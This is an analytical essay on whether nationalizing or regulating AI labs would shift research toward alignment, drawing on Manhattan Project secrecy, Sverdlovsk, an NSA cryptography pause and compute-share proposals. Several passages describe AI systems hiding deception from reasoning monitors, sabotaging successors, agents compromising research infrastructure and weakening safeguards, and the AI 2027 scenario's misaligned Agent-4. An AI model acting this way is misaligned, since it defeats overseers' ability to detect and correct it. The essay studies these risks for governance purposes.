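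Outside review matters more for results that are hard to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack on a cipher by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. A subtle improvement to an attack is much harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Most alignment claims are closer to these harder cases. If a team reports that its method detects deception, nobody can check the claim just by running the method and counting its errors, because nobody knows for certain which models are deceptive.

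### Oak Ridge

Merging the labs wouldn't help if managers then stopped their teams from talking to each other. The Army did this in the Manhattan Project. Its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium, and few of the staff knew it was for a bomb. One veteran told the Nuclear Museum that people at Oak Ridge never said "uranium", and that managers discouraged them from learning anything their jobs didn't require. In the museum's *Life at Oak Ridge*, another veteran, Robert Kupp, recalled that young engineers like him had no way of knowing how much material a weapon needed.

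In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy nearly caused a disaster. Oak Ridge's staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, even with instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting the plant. The Army objected because its policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said yes, and it hadn't occurred to them that it might explode until he asked about it.

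The Army had misjudged the danger. Officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. By modern figures, a bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction, while a solution in water needs less than one kilogram. The radiation from such a reaction could kill everyone nearby, though there wouldn't be an atomic explosion.

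Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together, and Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the results. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had thought, because Segrè had noticed a large pile of boxes in one room but not another pile on the other side of the wall. The remedies were fairly simple, such as spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons.

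A colonel wanted Feynman to give Oak Ridge's staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that the staff had to understand the rules to follow them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain everything. The plant's engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

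An AI project could make a similar mistake. Suppose one team reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. A second team, which doesn't know this, trains the model to stop writing anything that looks suspicious. The model may go on deceiving people without writing about it, and the first team will report that the problem has gone away. Each team has done its job properly, and only someone who knows what both teams are doing can see the danger.

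Feynman told this story long after the war to entertain an audience, and he is its hero. Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, warns that physicists' memoirs of Los Alamos agree on the main facts but differ starkly in how they interpret them. Private companies can also leave workers ignorant of the risks. A privately owned fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, hadn't properly trained its workers about the danger of a chain reaction. In 1999 they set one off by pouring too much enriched uranium solution into a tank, and two of them died. Such accidents can happen without secrecy, but at Oak Ridge secrecy was official policy, and the Army initially took the staff's alarm as proof that Segrè should have told them nothing.

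Secrecy can also make people slower. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The speedup probably exaggerates the effect of telling them, because the group also got a new manager and learned to run several problems at once. But the soldiers invented some of the improvements themselves, which would have been hard when they didn't know what they were calculating.

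### Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over the city's southern edge. At least 66 people died. Nobody at the plant warned the city's hospitals, and doctors suspected anthrax only after an autopsy on April 10, about a week after the first patients fell ill. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it. His supervisor didn't copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without a filter. Alibek heard this second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

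Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, where some leading scientists found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores instead of eating them. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

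The Soviet Union had an unusually strong reason to lie because it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Democracies have courts and a free press and can be much more open. When a model under test harmed outsiders, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report within months. It could do this partly because its work was already public. Disclosing an accident in a classified project could reveal that the programme existed.

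An AI accident could also be easier to hide. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people and animals downwind, and outsiders could still reconstruct it 13 years later. If a model tried to sabotage its successor inside a classified data center, the only evidence might be logs that the project controlled. A manager afraid of losing the project could tell a minister that the attempt was a software fault, and the minister would have no one else to ask.

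### The cryptography pause

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had been testing unreleased models and had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

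Google paused too, and Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and let the agency see any important findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

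In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) didn't mention a pause. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they wouldn't publish their methods. The day before, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published a warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and the companies repeated it.

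*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about a weakness while people need time to fix it, but objects to slowing the search for weaknesses. Goldwasser argues that cryptography is strong because generations of outsiders have tried to break it in public. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but many people without one agree with her. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the government couldn't "maintain a monopoly over math".

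The NSA still had a good reason for caution, because banks and hospitals were using the weakened encryption and replacing it takes years. Sam Altman said the government was right to make this decision. VandeHei also thought officials had handled it well. Their public warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

Goldwasser's distinction also applies to alignment. If researchers found a phrase that made a widely used model act against its users, they should keep it secret until the developer had fixed the model. But if officials responded by letting only a small cleared team look for such phrases, the next one would probably take longer to find. One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. A similar pause in alignment research would be worse if capabilities research continued.

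The government did all this without owning a share of either company. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as a kind of secret regulatory regime, and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Some of those decisions may have been excellent for alignment, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know which models the government stopped or why.

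### Publishing alignment methods only

A state might avoid much of this damage by keeping its models secret while publishing its alignment research. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum essay, proposes that governments publish their alignment failures and the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment. Other countries' models would then become safer too, and outsiders could look for flaws in the methods. The essay claims that governments would lose almost no strategic advantage by doing this, because alignment methods don't help anyone build bigger models.

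The essay concedes one exception, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models both better behaved and more useful. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. The essay suggests removing the details that would help capabilities and accepting a small loss when that can't be done.

The loss could be larger than the essay suggests. A country that can't trust its strongest model may not dare to use it for research or war, so a method that makes the model trustworthy also makes it usable. Publishing tests and monitoring methods is also risky, because developers could train future models on the descriptions, by accident or on purpose, and those models might learn how to pass the tests.

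An extension of the race model shows when a state should publish anyway. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has a 30% chance. The American AI would have an 80% chance of working as intended, and the Chinese one 50%. Publishing a new method raises the Chinese AI's chance of working as intended to 70%, but also raises China's chance of winning to 35%.

| | Keep it secret | Publish it |
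|---|---|---|
| Safe American win | 56% | 52% |
| Safe Chinese win | 15% | 24.5% |
| Disaster | 29% | 23.5% |

Publishing makes the world safer but costs the United States four percentage points of victory. If $e$ is American enmity toward China, the United States has a higher expected payoff from publishing when

$$0.52 + 0.245(1-e) > 0.56 + 0.15(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad e < 0.58$$

A very hostile government would keep the method secret, even though publishing it would make a disaster less likely. If the method didn't help China win, the United States would do better to publish it whenever enmity is below 1.

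Governments have faced this choice with the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing the locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Officials could explain the general idea without exposing the weapon's design, but it was harder to share the engineering safely. Alignment research probably divides similarly. A state could safely publish a finding that a certain training method teaches models to lie, but the evidence might be a detailed record of how it trained its best model.

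Someone would also have to review each paper, and would have the same reasons for caution as a drug reviewer. The forum essay predicts that agencies will resist publication. It argues that legislators should require them to publish and that an independent body should decide what counts as alignment. That seems right, because otherwise the reviewers would have good reason to classify everything.

### Pay and hiring

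A state project also needs people who can do the research. The ordinary American civil service pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, while Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting stock. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. An alignment researcher who moved from a lab to an ordinary government job could easily lose most of their income.

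The pay gap matters less for a full takeover, because a government that spent hundreds of billions on chips could also afford the researchers. Paying 400 alignment researchers $1.5 million each would cost $600 million a year. The obstacle is mostly legal, and Congress could remove it by creating a special pay scale or letting a contractor employ the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos during World War II, and a contractor still runs it.

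Governments already have more technical staff than people tend to assume. The UK institute had over 100 in 2025, compared with Olson's estimate of roughly 373 safety staff at four leading American companies. The NSA employs many of the world's best code-breakers, and VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the strongest models. But its expertise is in finding security weaknesses, and someone who can break into a network may know very little about how training gives a model its goals.

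The UK institute's recruits show that pay isn't decisive. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. All three joined small public bodies that published much of their work, so their choices are weak evidence of how many others would join a secret weapons laboratory.

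Los Alamos is a precedent for recruiting top researchers into secret government work. Many of the world's best physicists agreed to live behind barbed wire in the desert, with censors reading their mail. Most of them believed they were racing Hitler to build the bomb, but they were also offered openness within the laboratory. The introduction to Serber (1992), *The Los Alamos Primer*, explains that scientists elsewhere in the project had learned only what they needed for their own work, while Oppenheimer promised that at Los Alamos they would know everything and could speak freely inside the fence. A state that wanted strong alignment researchers could make the same offer, though it would have to accept some risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who took part in the open discussions at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union.

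### Who would stay after a takeover

A government that buys a lab gets its chips and models, but the lab's employees can quit. Many of them aren't American, and the United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that only 37% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, while 38% had earned theirs in China. Some of those who studied in China have since become citizens, but a government in a race with China would be particularly reluctant to clear them.

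Governments have made exceptions when they wanted people badly enough. Segrè and Enrico Fermi began working on the bomb as Italian citizens while the United States was at war with Italy. After the war, officials were less flexible. In 1950 they revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

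Other researchers would leave for political reasons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. Alignment researchers might be especially likely to object to weapons work. Many joined Anthropic because of its principles, and the Pentagon has since punished the company for two of those principles. But some researchers who distrust their executives might prefer to work for an elected government. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, and a public project with a serious safety mission might attract some of those who leave.

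If a quarter of the 373 safety staff couldn't get clearances, 15% of the rest refused to work for the government, and 15% of those who remained quit over pay, about 200 would be left, or 54%. AI models could do much of the missing work in the window, but people would still have to judge whether the models' research was good, so losing half of the best judges could do more harm than losing half of the programmers.

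Clearances would also take time. In 2025 a top secret investigation typically took around eight months, and a new project might not be able to wait that long. The government could issue temporary clearances, or let uncleared researchers study weaker models outside the classified project. The uncleared researchers would be in roughly the position of university researchers now, and might miss problems that appear only in the strongest models.

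### Freedom to object

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

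Private employees therefore aren't completely free to object, but these three could still tell the public what had happened. Others spoke out when they resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and a surge of public attention followed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken".

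In a classified American project, Korbak could have gone to prison for giving secrets to an evaluator without a clearance. Staff can legally take classified concerns to the congressional intelligence committees or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The law forbids managers to punish them by taking away the clearances they need to do their jobs. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review whether a decision to deny a clearance was right.

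Resigning doesn't restore the freedom to speak. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. Somebody in Coxon's position could probably still say in general terms that the project was dangerous, but would need the government's permission to explain why.

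The official channels do have some advantages. An inspector general can demand documents from an agency, which METR can't do at a company. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The complaint reached Congress within weeks and led to an impeachment, but the following year Trump fired the inspector general who had passed it on. A complaint about alignment would also have to persuade members of Congress who may know little about AI and couldn't show the evidence to most outside experts.

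The Manhattan Project's scientists had the same problem. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first made surrender terms public and Japan refused them. They sent it through official channels, as the rules required. The petition never reached Truman, and the government kept it classified for years after the war.

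## Which forms of state control would turn AI research to alignment

A state project that lost half of its alignment researchers could still do more alignment work than the labs do now if it assigned that work to AI models. A director can reassign chips faster than people, so one who cared about alignment could raise its share of the chips very quickly, though a successor who didn't care could reverse the change just as fast.

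### How quickly effort moves

OpenAI's 2026 figures give some idea of both speeds. The number of workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face hack in July. Other research areas may have grown too, so alignment's share could have risen by much less than 77%.

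A lab's managers can shift a large part of its computing power to safety within days when they want to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company responded when it found on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its newest class of models, Astra, went to testing safety and security improvements.

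On August 7 OpenAI restricted Astra further because it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power Astra used for this kind of training fell another 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concluded that when a new rule stops researchers from using one model, they find other uses for the chips.

A limit on capabilities research therefore doesn't guarantee more alignment research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. About 70% of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, whose share of the total rises from 19% to 51%. A state project might have no paying customers, but the army, the spy agencies and the Energy Department would all want the freed computing power.

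### Setting the tasks and checking the results

Doubling the alignment team's chips wouldn't double the number of good research questions, because somebody still has to decide what the models should work on. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and its researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Even under a generous director, a team under pressure to show results might have its models work on making answers more polite, which would count as alignment but do little to reveal a deceptive model.

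Somebody has to check the agents' answers. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, measuring each task by how long it would take a person. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

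A 46% success rate can be very useful or almost useless, depending on how easily people can spot the failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and get 46 right, and reviewers accept every correct result along with any wrong ones they miss.

| Wrong results the reviewers catch | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 94% |
| 50% | 27 | 63% |
| 10% | 49 | 49% |

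Most failures in ordinary programming belong near the top of the table, because the program crashes or gives the wrong output. Alignment research has more of the failures at the bottom, such as a deception detector that finds nothing because it doesn't work.

But a task can be easy to check and still hard to hand over to agents. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's success rates for agents as 79% at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, even though engineers can check that code fairly easily by running it. Monitoring a training run sounds much closer to alignment, but many of the problems it is meant to catch, such as a crash, leave obvious signs, whereas a model hiding its goals would try not to leave any.

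Neither rate measures how often agents succeed at alignment research. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and many of the most important alignment tasks would be in that group. So the 46% probably overstates how much alignment work a project could hand over to agents today.

Some alignment tasks are easy to check. If an agent finds a question that makes a model lie, a person can confirm it by asking the question again. Researchers can also plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether an agent's method finds it. It is much harder to tell whether the same method would find a flaw that nobody planted, in a stronger model. A project that rewarded its teams for the number of results would get plenty of easily checked research and very little on that harder question.

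Checking also takes people's time. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If a person needs an hour to check a workday of an agent's work, checking already takes almost six hours of each researcher's day, and doubling the number of agents would raise that to more than 11. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results.

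Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, and OpenAI still had trouble checking it. On October 6 it released a large set of results from an internal model, then the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. AI agents doing alignment research might also interfere with the checking. OpenAI reported that month that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI systems. A state project that gave half its chips to alignment agents and kept a dozen people to supervise them would take the same risk on a larger scale.

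### Leaders who believe the danger is real

State control would turn AI research to alignment only if whoever allocates the chips thinks misaligned AI might cause a disaster. Under the earlier formula for how much an owner should spend, a state that puts the risk at 0.1% spends no more than a company that puts it at 10%. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes its strategies mainly by belief in the risk and political support.

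| Plan | Who supports it | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |

A national project would match Plan B only if the government wanted to use its lead for safety. If the government took over the labs to win an arms race, alignment researchers would be in the same position as in Plan D, asking for chips from leaders with other priorities. A private company willing to spend nine months on alignment would then do better than the state. Government support can also change quickly, since a frightening accident could move a government from Plan D to Plan B within weeks.

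*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the same point. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has handed most of its research to a model called Agent-4, and the company's researchers find evidence that the model is misaligned. An Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do while China is only about two months behind.

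In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside alignment researchers and builds weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American competitors' chips, which makes up for some of the lost time. People keep control of AI, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

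The two endings start from the same committee, company and evidence, and only the vote differs. This is fiction, so it can't show how a real committee would vote. But it illustrates that including officials in the decision doesn't settle whether research turns to alignment. In the better ending, the government moves chips without first buying the company.

There is some evidence that believing AI is dangerous changes what leaders do. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A leader can sincerely believe in the danger and still carry on because stopping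 alone looks pointless.

### Time that rivals can't take away

A lead lets a worried director pause to do alignment research, and the timing of the pause matters. Suppose the imaginary state project has time for only one six-month pause, which would produce 150 units of alignment research if taken now. If better models will quadruple the project's research effort within a year, the same pause a year from now would produce 600 units.

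But waiting is risky. If there is more than a 75% chance that China will have caught up by then, the later pause is worth less than 150 units on average, so the project should pause now. The stronger models might also be too dangerous to use. And a director might keep postponing the pause because next year's models will be even more useful, and so never pause.

A verified agreement would remove the need for a lead, because neither side would fall behind by stopping. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic, which won't pause alone, calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

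Dean and Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, have the most detailed proposal for doing this. Each company would log everything its chips do, including who started the job and which code and data it used. AI models and people would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says aren't capabilities research. An outside auditor would check them.

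Dean and Larsen concede that companies could game the basic version, for example by using chips elsewhere or by giving capabilities research another name. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. It would be much harder for China and the United States to read each other's logs than for an American auditor to read OpenAI's. But rivals have cooperated on verification before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions in 1988.

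### A share fixed in law

A legal minimum for alignment's share of computing power would save the alignment team from having to argue for it every quarter. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, but the team had no way to enforce the promise. If a statute gave alignment a fixed share of a state project's current computing power, a director who wanted to cut that share would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

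Congress has fixed shares like this before. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set aside about 3% of its National Institutes of Health budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics, and a 1993 law raised the minimum to 5%. The ethics programme outlasted the project. But its researchers had no say over the sequencing, and they didn't compete with it for scarce machines. An alignment minimum of 20% would meet far more resistance, especially in a race.

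It would also be a big change even for a safety-minded lab. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is the best figure of its kind for any leading lab, although it covers a single week, and safety is a broader category than alignment. To reach 20% without adding chips, Anthropic would have to more than triple the computing power it gives to safety.

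The definition of alignment research matters as much as the percentage. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This would make it harder for labs to present product improvements as alignment, but it would exclude some real alignment work, including much reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the 6% measurement error in their proposal means six percentage points of a lab's computing power, a dishonest lab could fake a safety share as large as the one Anthropic reported.

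A legal minimum for alignment spending would probably become a maximum as well, since a director required to spend 15% could point to the law when refusing anyone who asked for 25%. A law also can't guarantee that the research is good. If the share tripled at once, the team might not have enough useful tasks ready or enough people to check the results, so Congress would do better to raise it in steps.

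### An authority outside the weapons chain of command

Taking the alignment team out of the weapons chain of command would change who decides between safety and speed when they conflict. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the fullest design for this. It proposes seven features, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on examples from other agencies, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development.

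| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff must report dangerous capabilities, and can dissent without revealing their names |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer pauses need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to approve or refuse major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for holes in the safety methods, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
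| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties |
| Automated research plan | The project limits what AI researchers may do, and prepares safety research to give them |

Nobody has tried all of these measures together, so the evidence for combining them is expert opinion and the track record of individual measures. For example, Toyota lets anyone on its production lines stop the line, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for resolving technical disagreements.

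Only the automated research plan directly assigns AI labor to alignment, and it doesn't specify how much. The board might do more for alignment. A supermajority of its members would have to approve a model before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to show this for very advanced models, so the project would probably have to pause. That would free people and chips for the research needed to win the board's approval, unless the director assigned them to other work.

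Hastings-Woodhouse wants the geopolitics office kept apart from the people building the AI, who could otherwise justify going faster by exaggerating China's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German progress had made their project less careful.

The president could undermine the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board in roughly the way the government appoints the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms. But in June 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said it was without cause. If a president could replace an AI board at will, it would last only until its first unpopular decision. The naval reactor programme has kept its independence for decades, but the Navy also wanted its reactors to work, and nobody was asking it to stop building them.

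### Reviewers with clearances

Outside reviewers would mainly improve the quality of the work, and they would make it harder for a director to call a weak programme an alignment programme. In a secret project, they would need clearances and the right to report their findings to somebody.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how this might be done. Anthropic could remove any private information from METR's October assessment, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed something and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. A cleared reviewer of a classified project could likewise tell the public that the risk was high and give Congress the reasons. The public would have to put a lot of trust in the reviewer's judgment, since METR thought much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

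Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from more than one organization, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That seems better than relying on one group, because a project can ignore one critic more easily than two who agree.

The government already consults outsiders with security clearances. JASON, a group of independent scientists, has advised it on secret technical questions since 1960. In 2006 the group reviewed evidence on how plutonium ages in American nuclear weapons and concluded that the plutonium in most types would last at least 100 years, far longer than officials had once assumed. This weakened the case for a large new factory to replace the plutonium parts. But in 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with JASON end, and the group survived because the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took it on. Reviewers of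 an AI project should therefore get their funding from outside the project.

### Keeping the people who can judge the work

AI agents could make up for some of the staff a takeover would drive away. OpenAI asked 101 people hypothetically how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that answer is right, a state project that lost 40% of its staff but kept its agents would be no worse off than one that kept all its staff but lost the agents.

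This comparison makes the state project look better than it should, because OpenAI's researchers were presumably imagining that they could choose whom to lose. After a takeover, the people who left would include some of the best judges of alignment research. Keeping the labs as contractors would help with pay and also let staff keep many of their colleagues.

### Wide shareholding instead of a takeover

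Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, proposes keeping AI companies private and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, which he calls open global investment. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from developing stronger models until they met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize them and back this promise with laws and treaties.

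The main benefit for alignment would come from rivals owning shares. If Chinese investors owned as much as a fifth of the leading American company, China would lose less if that company won. In the race model, if this cut Chinese enmity from 0.8 to 0.6, a project with a lead of 0.2 could raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.33. Bostrom accepts that China might build its own systems anyway. The US government also seems unlikely to welcome Chinese shareholders while it restricts chip sales to China.

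Wide shareholding would do little by itself to raise the share of spending that goes to alignment, because small shareholders can't monitor a data center. A larger increase would have to come from the host government's rules, which the government could write under any form of private ownership. Bostrom's proposal that the government promise not to nationalize would also remove one threat that might make companies obey those rules.

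### Three worked cases

The table shows the measure of useful alignment effort for three of the many possible combinations of these conditions and for the private labs from the original example. All the numbers are invented.

The crash project has twice the labs' research effort because a frightened government has bought it every chip it can find. The government wants weapons, so alignment gets 3% of that effort, and secrecy lowers the quality of the work. In the next case, the labs stay private but sign government contracts that require them to devote 15% of their effort to alignment. The added work is less useful than what they do now, so average quality falls to 0.8. The merged project loses a fifth of the labs' effort to resignations and confusion, but it has a large lead, an independent authority that reserves 30% of its effort for alignment, and teams that share their findings.

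| | Private labs | Crash weapons project | Labs under contract | Merged project with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research effort per year | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Alignment share | 5% | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| Quality of the work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Useful alignment effort per year | 25 | 24 | 60 | 132 |
| Capabilities effort per year | 475 | 970 | 425 | 280 |
| Useful alignment effort per 475 units of capabilities effort | 25 | 12 | 67 | 224 |

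The crash project does almost as much useful alignment research per year as the labs do, but it makes its models stronger about twice as fast. By the time it has done as much capabilities research as the labs do in a year, it has done less than half as much useful alignment research. With these numbers, the project would have to raise its alignment share from 3% to about 6.2% to match the labs on the last line of the table, and its commanders would have to accept slightly slower capabilities progress.

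Contracts with the labs would improve on the present arrangement only if auditors could tell alignment work from relabeled capabilities research. Suppose the labs change nothing except to relabel 50 units of capabilities research as alignment. They would report a 15% share but do 25 units of useful alignment work, the same as before. Auditors would need the logging system and the definition of alignment to detect this.

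The merged project gets by far the best result, but little of its advantage comes from merging. If the government instead required a 30% share for alignment in the labs' contracts, and the labs kept a quality of 0.8, they would do 120 units of useful work a year, compared with the merged project's 132. The case for a merger is that a country with a large lead could sustain a 30% share, while competing companies with a foreign rival close behind could not.

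If the lead disappeared, the president might overrule the authority and cut the share back to 5%. The merged project would then do only 22 units of useful alignment work a year, fewer than the labs do now. If the authority had at least a 35% chance of keeping its 30% share, the project would still beat the 15% contracts on average. That chance would have to be about 89% for the project to beat contracts that required 30% and held.
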